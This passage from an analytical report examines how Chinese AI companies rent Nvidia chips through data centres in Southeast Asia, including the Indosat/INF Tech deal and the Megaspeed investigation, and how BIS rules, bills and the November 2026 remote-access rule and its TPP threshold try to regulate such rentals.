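The Journal traced a second arrangement in November 2025 and this time named the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* (2025) summarises the sales. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres built them into 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 in all, and sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025 for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

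| | Malaysia, March 2025 | Indonesia, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About 300 Nvidia servers | 32 racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips |
| Owner | Not named; probably the data centre or a leasing company | Indosat |
| Host | A data centre in Malaysia | Indosat, at its site in Jakarta |
| Paying customer | A Chinese AI developer, through a company in Kuala Lumpur | INF Tech |
| User | The developer's engineers | INF Tech, for AI in finance and health |

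Indosat, an Indonesian company, bought the chips because a Chinese company, INF Tech, wanted to use them. Aivres had already found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat bought the racks once the contract was signed. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed.

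Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal, and each step supports that view. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres within the United States, so that sale was not an export. The shipment to Jakarta was an export, but it went to an Indonesian company that was not on the Entity List. INF Tech received no chips. PC Gamer wrongly says the chips "made their way to China". If they had, the sale would have needed a licence.

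PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, which sold the servers to Indosat. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 over claims that it had worked on military supercomputers, but did not list Aivres. Asia Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur and cites a New York Times finding that it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used those servers. The sale to Indosat was less than 2 per cent of that total.

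INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers went through the same checks. Outsiders cannot easily verify either statement, and no BIS rule at the time required anyone to do so.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given BIS an opportunity to block the deal, which it did not have in 2025. Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have stopped the deal, and TechSpot describes it as treating overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation, but these claims are probably too strong. The racks have a combined TPP of about 92 million, more than three times what one buyer could have bought in a year without a licence, so Indosat would have had to apply for one. However, its order would have used only about 12 per cent of Indonesia's allocation, and BIS meant to approve most applications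 within an allocation. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that the conditions for buyers could have included a bar on Chinese users.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

Two thousand chips is a small cluster for the largest developers. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Aolani, a Southeast Asian company, was buying the servers from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 gave Tencent the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese cloud company, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

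Nobody has a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. The upper figure assumes that Chinese companies rent every chip available to rent. To calculate it, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that cloud companies do not own and those that American AI developers use. The lower figure comes from known rentals, and King thinks the true total is probably close to it if the reports of those rentals are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate a total of about 1 million.

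A December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's estimate. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the report's finding that about 13 per cent of China's remote access is to data centres in the United States. Most of that share is ByteDance, which the report estimates will rent the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of the year. If each is equivalent to two and a half H100s, ByteDance's American rentals come to 150,000 H100-equivalents. Since these make up most of the 13 per cent, the worldwide total would be at least 1.15 million. This agrees well with ChinaTalk's estimate, but partly by luck, because the report's range for ByteDance runs from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

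The significance of a million rented H100-equivalents depends on how much computing power China has at home, which is also disputed. King reports that the rented chips, on ChinaTalk's figure, would increase China's domestic computing power by at least 80 per cent, which implies a domestic stock of 1.25 million or less. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies a stock of around 2 million, which the rented chips would increase by half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI to estimate a stock of about 2.8 million, though that figure may already include some rented chips.

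On these figures, Chinese companies gained at least as much computing power by renting chips as by smuggling them, with much less legal risk. The chips they rent are often better than those they could legally buy, since Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China.

### Is renting as good as owning?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. Rogelberg also quotes him calling remote access "a feature" of the earlier policy. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips for remote use, and it usually argues that the United States benefits if the world's cloud services run on American hardware.

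Huang is mostly right about training a model. The weights are the same wherever the chips are, and the customer can copy them home. But unlike an owner, a company that rents chips can lose access to them if relations break down. A Chinese company that relies on rented chips to run a service for millions of users is more exposed to this risk than one that rents them for a few months of training, because the service needs computing power every day.

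Renting also gives governments a chance to monitor how chips are used. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer renting in third countries to renting in the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. That advantage is mostly theoretical if nobody tracks the rentals, and King is not aware of any cloud company that tells the US government how much computing power it rents to Chinese customers.

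### Four attempts to regulate the customer

BIS made its first attempt in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the real owners behind a company, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to make foreign resellers run the same checks, and to report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. BIS took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule.

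The proposal applied to American providers and resellers of their services, so it would have revealed a good deal about Chinese customers of Amazon or Microsoft but done little about the two cases above. Indosat rents out its own machines rather than reselling an American provider's services.

In May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on training AI models. BIS said that a licence may be necessary if a seller knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to Americans who help with the training. Huang and Lin describe the guidance too broadly, as a warning to American companies to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese models.

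This applied existing end-use controls, including the one on services that BIS had cited in 2009. It did not restrict INF Tech's rental as long as nobody knew of a military purpose. It is also difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, which can summarise medical records and intercepted messages equally well. When training begins, the developer may not have decided who will use the model.

BIS went further in January 2026, but only for chips that go to China itself. Its new policy of case-by-case review covers exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, qualifies. An exporter must meet a long list of conditions in the Federal Register (2026), several of which concern remote users:

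- The recipient must describe how it checks its customers, so as to keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or have a parent company there.
- A recipient that rents out the chips, and its customers, must not pass on weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

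Total exports of a chip to China also may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers, measured by TPP, and American orders come first. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. Only exports from the United States qualify, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on its way to China. Baker McKenzie links this route to a 25 per cent tariff that President Trump imposed on such chips the same day, after saying that the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

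These conditions, which took effect on 15 January 2026, were the most detailed BIS had set for remote users. They depend heavily on the Chinese recipient, which supplies the list of customers. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but it would have trouble finding an undeclared user of a data centre in China. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the condition on weights, read literally, would forbid this for any model trained on a licensed H200.

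The policy also created odd incentives. A Chinese cloud company could apply to import H200s and list its users. BIS would normally refuse the same chips to the company's Malaysian subsidiary. But if the subsidiary rented newer Blackwell chips from a Malaysian owner, it needed no licence and nobody had to send BIS a list of users.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. The 2018 law behind the EAR lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items, and the bill would add remote access to those items. BIS could then require a licence for the rental, and providers could no longer rely on the 2009 reasoning. The bill would not ban any rental directly, since BIS would still have to write the rules. The Senate does not appear to have passed it.

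In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. Gottheimer said that adversaries should not evade the controls by "renting what they can't buy". But if reporting is voluntary, companies are unlikely to file many reports about their largest customers.

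In November 2026, with neither bill enacted, BIS imposed a licence requirement on chips going into foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. This narrowed the old exemption for cloud services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

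## Megaspeed: a Singapore company with Chinese customers

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia servers for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented out their computing power. Its largest known customer was a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Until November 2026, US law generally allowed such rentals. On 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people for allegedly moving servers into China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Moving the servers there without a licence would have been illegal. Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

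The case provides unusually good evidence about this kind of business because Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and two House committees questioned Nvidia's executives.

### From founding to indictment

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today. Most of the later dates come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirming a criminal investigation.

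| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Alice Huang founds Megaspeed, and Nvidia approves it as a partner |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export violations |
| March 2025 | Megaspeed records deposits of $3.6 billion from Alibaba's subsidiary |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
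| June or October 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed |
| 16 November 2026 | The US government confirms the criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | The US government blacklists Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the indictment |

According to the joint statement, Nvidia decided in June 2025 to stop selling. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he made the decision in October. He was certain about October but unsure about anything earlier, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis of the transcript.

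Megaspeed recorded an $804 million order for new Nvidia chips in July 2025. If Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, Megaspeed still expected to get the chips from a server maker. If not, Nvidia was still willing to supply Megaspeed two months after investigators had asked about its sales to the company.

Megaspeed made several of its largest recorded deals after the Commerce Department opened its investigation, and it was blacklisted 17 months after the joint inspection. BIS could have acted sooner, without a public accusation, by sending Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to Megaspeed. There is no public sign that it did. BIS may have lacked evidence or wanted to avoid alerting suspects, but Megaspeed could keep ordering chips in the meantime.

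### Who paid for the chips

Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about US$13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the title gives the value in Singapore dollars). Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears repeatedly in the records as a customer. Under the headquarters test, Apex needed a US licence to buy advanced chips, but it could rent them from Megaspeed.

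Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits by Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat, the Indonesian telecoms company, paid about $3.1 million for each of its racks of 72 Blackwell chips, so Apex seems to have agreed to advance roughly the full price of the hardware.

This would explain how a company with no revenue in 2023 could order billions of dollars' worth of servers two years later. If its main customer paid in advance, Megaspeed did not need a bank loan to buy them. Reuters had reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

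Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered much of the hardware from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Indosat. Some of these orders closely match agreements with Apex in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters list of the largest entries:

| Order from Aivres | Agreement with Apex |
|---|---|
| 249 units with GB300 Blackwell chips: $804 million, plus $136 million for components | 44,820 petaflops of computing power: $1.1 billion |
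| 2,248 servers with H200 chips: $547 million | 2,248 "computing modules": $445 million |

The first match takes some arithmetic. At $3.2 million each, the 249 units are almost certainly racks of 72 chips. Each chip performs about 2.5 petaflops, or 2.5 quadrillion operations per second, with 16-bit numbers:

249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops

This is exactly the amount in the agreement, which set a delivery date of 28 February 2026. Megaspeed very probably ordered these racks to supply Apex.

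The matches also suggest that the $13.3 billion total counts some hardware twice, once when Megaspeed buys it and again when Apex rents it. These two pairs of entries add up to about $3 billion but involve only about $1.5 billion of equipment. The Straits Times warns that the total includes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licences.

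Megaspeed's largest orders from Aivres still came to about $2.5 billion. If the H100 and H200 servers held the usual eight chips each, these orders covered about 52,000 of those chips and 18,000 Blackwells. The H100s and H200s alone would slightly exceed the 50,000 H100s that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed for all of Malaysia from 2025 to 2027.

In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with the Malaysian company YTL for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity. Megaspeed had to provide a $300 million bank guarantee. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, so the site could power about 700 of them, slightly more than the 615 systems in Apex's larger deposit. Other entries cover projects in Thailand and Indonesia.

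Apex also paid for the computing power as it used it. Entries from late 2024 record monthly service agreements of about $14 million to $16 million each. Megaspeed would therefore have carried little of the usual risk of a cloud company, which buys expensive chips before it knows whether customers will rent them.

A customer that advances the full price of a server resembles a buyer. As with the 300 servers rented in Malaysia, BIS might have treated the deal as a transfer that needed a licence, although the refundable deposits and the contracts for computing power suggest a rental.

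Alibaba disputes the blacklisting of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. The records do not contradict this. They do not identify the end users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

### The alleged shipments to China

The evidence for illegal shipments comes mainly from a criminal case that did not initially mention Megaspeed. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro. One of the three has pleaded guilty.

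The indictment of December 2026 adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, as a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao conspired with Liaw, Chang and others to send servers with Nvidia chips to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors allege that he financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments. They also allege that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

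No court has ruled on these allegations. Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Liaw is awaiting trial, while the Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives. If Liaw is tried alone, the trial might test only part of the case about Megaspeed.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers that prosecutors connect with Shao at more than 1,000, which seems to be far fewer than Megaspeed ordered for its rental business. Megaspeed's orders from Aivres priced an H100 server at about $245,000, so 1,000 similar servers would cost about $245 million, about a tenth of the $2.5 billion in the original case. This comparison is rough because newer servers cost more and the exact number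 is unclear.

The indictment and the Reuters records also seem to concern mostly different equipment. Oreskovic notes that the indictment refers to a publicly traded American server maker, which appears to be Super Micro, while the largest orders in the records went to Aivres. The records are therefore good evidence of Megaspeed's business with Alibaba but weak evidence of smuggling, and it would be wrong to describe the whole $13.3 billion as smuggled chips.

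Alibaba also had little need to smuggle hardware that it could legally use in Malaysia. A customer with military ties might have a stronger motive, because it would probably not want to run sensitive work on servers that a foreign government could inspect. But smuggling and lawful rental can look the same to a seller, because an order for 1,000 servers does not show whether they will stay in Malaysia. A company with a large, lawful rental business would therefore have a plausible explanation for almost any purchase.

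Bloomberg found another possible sign of diversion in China itself. According to Free Malaysia Today, two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. That link does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed.

Some US officials have also accused Alice Huang of having links to Chinese intelligence. China calls the reports about her groundless and a smear, and Reuters could not verify them. Sharpe Research reports that Singapore gave her a stern warning over possibly inaccurate declarations but found insufficient evidence of an offence and did not investigate her for espionage. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that Singapore barred her from returning and that investigations continue.

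### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia first reviewed Megaspeed in 2023. A committee aide told Teter that the company had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter replied that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

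A lack of revenue is weak evidence on its own, since every cloud company starts without any. But BIS's published list of red flags includes a customer with "little or no business background", so Nvidia at least had a reason to ask more questions before making large sales.

The unclear ownership was more serious. From November 2023, the headquarters test required a licence for sales to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Nvidia therefore could not be sure its sales were legal without knowing who owned the company.

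Nvidia describes its policy as "strictly following" the government's lists of sanctioned companies and prohibited end users. Such lists are little help with a company that is only a few days old. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed three years after its founding, when the company had already recorded most of its known orders.

Nvidia learned more as the business grew. It knew in late 2024 that the Commerce Department was checking shipments to Megaspeed after delivery, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked for its sales records. Later that year, Teter said, Nvidia's staff tried to check a site in Malaysia and were told they could not open the crates.

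Teter then put Megaspeed on Nvidia's internal "no-sell" list. He testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government, and that he still did not know of Megaspeed diverting any chips to China. BIS was already investigating by then, but knowing that an inspection had been refused at a site with thousands of servers would have helped it.

Nvidia also does not automatically tell server makers when it puts a company on the list. This is a large gap because Megaspeed bought its servers from companies like Aivres. A server maker that already had Nvidia's chips in stock could have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing about Nvidia's decision.

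Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". In the Aivres orders, Aivres bought from Nvidia, Megaspeed bought from Aivres, and Apex rented from Megaspeed, so the phrase fits Apex. But Megaspeed was one step closer to Nvidia, and Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are.

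Teter compared Nvidia's chips to laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers do not know where every unit ends up. The comparison is reasonable for a single processor but less so for a rack of 72, which weighs more than a tonne, costs over $3 million and needs a specially equipped building. A supplier can ask to see such a rack, as Nvidia tried to do in Malaysia, but it cannot tell from one visit where the equipment will be a month later.

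Small losses would be harder to notice. Teter did not know whether 50 missing Blackwell chips would have caused Nvidia to suspect diversion. Fifty chips would be less than 0.3 per cent of the roughly 18,000 in Megaspeed's July 2025 order. Under BIS's rule for counting high-bandwidth memory, a discrepancy is a red flag only if it exceeds 1 per cent.

### Who was responsible inside Nvidia?

Jensen Huang told the House committees that Teter had ultimate responsibility for export compliance, but later described that responsibility as shared. Teter said the compliance team reported to him but called the work a companywide effort and agreed that no single person was in charge. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) adds that Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it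 had stopped selling to the company. The summary comes from the committee's majority, which is critical of Nvidia, but Sharpe Research's reading of the transcripts also suggests that responsibility was unclear.

There was also a conflict of interest. Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang that, by his account, began in late 2024, when her company was already a major customer and under investigation. He did not disclose the relationship at the time. In spring or summer 2025, Teter learned that Jensen Huang, his chief executive, had met a lawyer for Megaspeed about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang.

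Teter then discussed Megaspeed with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and told Megaspeed's lawyers what he had learned. When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He maintains he acted in Nvidia's interests.

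BIS relies on sellers to investigate their own customers as part of enforcement, but here the seller's senior lawyer was asking the regulator about an investigation into a customer and sharing the answers with that customer. Teter also testified that he told Jensen Huang about the no-sell decision "right away" and that Huang accepted it. Huang told senators that he did not recall when he had heard about the decision and that he had only recently learned the reason for it.

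Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. Scribner reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence he broke the law. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme.

### What the law required and what Nvidia chose to do

Much of what Nvidia did or failed to do about Megaspeed was voluntary. The table shows what the EAR generally required before the November 2026 rule. A licence or a letter from BIS can add duties.

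| Step | Does US law require it? | What happened with Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | Yes | The ownership was unclear |
| Resolve red flags before shipping | Yes; BIS may otherwise infer knowledge of a violation | Nvidia says it found none in 2023 |
| Keep sales records and give them to BIS on request | Yes | BIS asked in May 2025; Nvidia says it has responded |
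| Inspect a customer's sites after delivery | No | Nvidia tried in Malaysia, but Megaspeed refused access |
| Stop selling to a company on no government list | Only if the seller knows, or has good reason to know, of a violation | Nvidia stopped in June or October 2025 |
| Tell the government about a suspicious customer | Generally no | Nvidia did not |
| Warn server makers about the customer | Generally no | Nvidia does not do this automatically |

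Nvidia's decision to stop selling is the hardest to classify. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar asked Teter why Nvidia had stopped when Megaspeed was on no government list. But a seller can break the law by supplying an unlisted company. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows the servers will go to a cloud company that is diverting chips.

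By October 2025, Nvidia knew about the government's inquiries and the refusal to open the crates. Under BIS's broad definition of knowledge, these facts could have counted against Nvidia if it had kept selling without an explanation, even though they did not prove diversion. No official had ordered Nvidia to stop when it did, but continuing would have been legally dangerous.

Nvidia had more freedom to decide whether to tell BIS, and it had reasons not to. A report could draw attention to Nvidia's own past sales, and a mistaken one could harm an innocent customer. A policy that BIS announced just before the Seagate penalty lets companies get credit for reporting others, but that credit is of little use to a seller that does not expect to be punished. A duty to report refused inspections would be a fairly small burden for a company like Nvidia, and BIS already imposes a similar duty for missing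 memory stacks.

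## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. If BIS had imposed this requirement two years earlier, Aivres would have had to consider who would use the servers and could not have relied on Megaspeed being Singaporean. The main customer, Apex, belongs to Alibaba.

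BIS issued the requirement as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond, and BIS may then revise the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice for the 132-page rule. The text refers to "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, but it covers the same chips as before.

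### A licence for the chips, not for the rental

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was a service and not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, finds that BIS has not entirely abandoned this position. Instead of controlling the rental, BIS made the licence for the chips depend on who will rent them. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if all of the following are true:

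1. The goods are advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately does not count.
2. The supplier exports them, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country.
3. They will go into a data centre that provides certain customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, directly or through intermediaries.
4. Those customers, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
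5. The supplier has "knowledge" of this, in BIS's broad sense of the word.

BIS calls this a logical extension of the headquarters test.

Under this method, the owner of a data centre in the United States could apparently rent its chips to a Chinese company without a licence. Selling chips within the United States is not an export, and an in-country transfer can only happen in a foreign country. By the estimate cited earlier, ByteDance will rent the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of 2026. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, but the one for data centres in the United States seems to remain open. Closing it would probably take a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

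BIS also removed the de minimis exemption for these cases. If a Japanese company builds a $10 million data centre inside a shipping container, including $2 million of US-origin AI chips, the US share is 20 per cent, below the usual 25 per cent limit. Under the new rule, the company cannot rely on that limit if it knows the chips will serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the chips remain subject to export controls even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign product.

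BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not committed to approving or refusing them. It normally refuses when a Chinese subsidiary wants to buy the chips, so renting them may still be easier than buying them. But case-by-case review can mean very different policies, and for H200 exports to China it came with a long list of conditions.

### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them:

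12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's GB300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, at about 15,000 trillion operations per second, and BIS counts whichever number format gives the highest total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying 15,000 by 4 bits gives each chip a TPP of about 60,000.

| Chip | TPP | Number at the threshold | Smallest installation above it |
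|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 servers of 8 chips |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 300 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| GB300 (newer Blackwell) | 60,000 | 200 | 3 racks of 72 chips |

Megaspeed recorded $3.2 million for each GB300 rack, so three racks cost less than $10 million at that price. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta are nearly eight times the threshold, and the 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia are at least 120 times the threshold. BIS set the threshold as a fixed number, so it will become stricter as chips improve.

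A Chinese developer that stayed just below the limit could still do research and train smaller models. With 760 chips like those DeepSeek used, it could repeat the training of V3 in about five months, but training a model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train the most advanced models at one data centre. It also restricts running models, since a popular chatbot can easily need more than 760 H100s.

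The threshold applies only to the computing power provided to customers from the listed countries, so a data centre with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a company in Shanghai without exceeding it. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, which would be true if the rule counted a data centre's total computing power.

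TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more computing than one that rents 7,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

### The rule applied to three data centres

A company in Osaka owns 10,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to an AI developer in Hangzhou. The rented chips total about 9.5 million TPP, so the company can buy more H100s for its Japanese customers without a licence. If it replaces the developer's chips with 600 GB200s, the total rises to 24 million and the supplier of the new chips needs a licence.

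The developer could also rent 600 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each rental would be below the threshold, and the operators might not know about one another. The developer would then have 6,000 chips, but it would have to train across distant sites, with the difficulties described earlier.

The second company operates two sites near Seoul, 80 kilometres apart, and rents 500 H100s at each to the same Chinese customer. Neither site exceeds the threshold, but together they provide nearly 16 million TPP. BIS adds the two sites together if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster define as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

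Operators already sell such systems. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one that joins two sites 83 kilometres apart with optical fibre and appears to customers as a single cluster. BIS's older definition of a supercomputer would not cover it.

If the two Korean sites share only a billing system, the company has a good argument that they are separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could keep an honest operator below the threshold, but a dishonest one could use the same approach to split up a large contract. The definition could cause more trouble for a global cloud company that manages dozens of sites as one system. If the sites count together, 1,000 small Chinese customers with one H100 each would put the company over the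 limit.

In the third case, a Norwegian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Danish company that uses AI to search for new medicines. The chips arrived lawfully and the customer has no connection with China. A year later, a pharmaceutical group in Shanghai buys the Danish company. The data centre then provides about 32 million TPP to a company whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

The rule covers such later changes, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original export. The Norwegian operator would need a licence to continue, or would have to cut the customer to about 760 chips. It would have no obvious grace period, because BIS's 90 days are for operators that were already serving Chinese customers when the rule came out. A prudent operator would therefore reserve the right to end the contract and require customers to announce a change of ownership in advance.

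If the Shanghai group bought only 40 per cent, the operator would face the uncertainty about parent companies that already affects chip sales.

### Ninety days for existing operators

A data centre that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese customers has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS must grant the licence by then, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS was slow. BIS chose an unusual sanction for operators that continue without a licence. They will "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips but is not in itself a fine.

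News reports have overstated what the 90 days cover. Johnson says they apply to companies with pending chip sales. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) says they apply to data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil that want to buy chips. In fact, new shipments needed a licence from the first day, although some already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

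### Five countries with a requirement of their own

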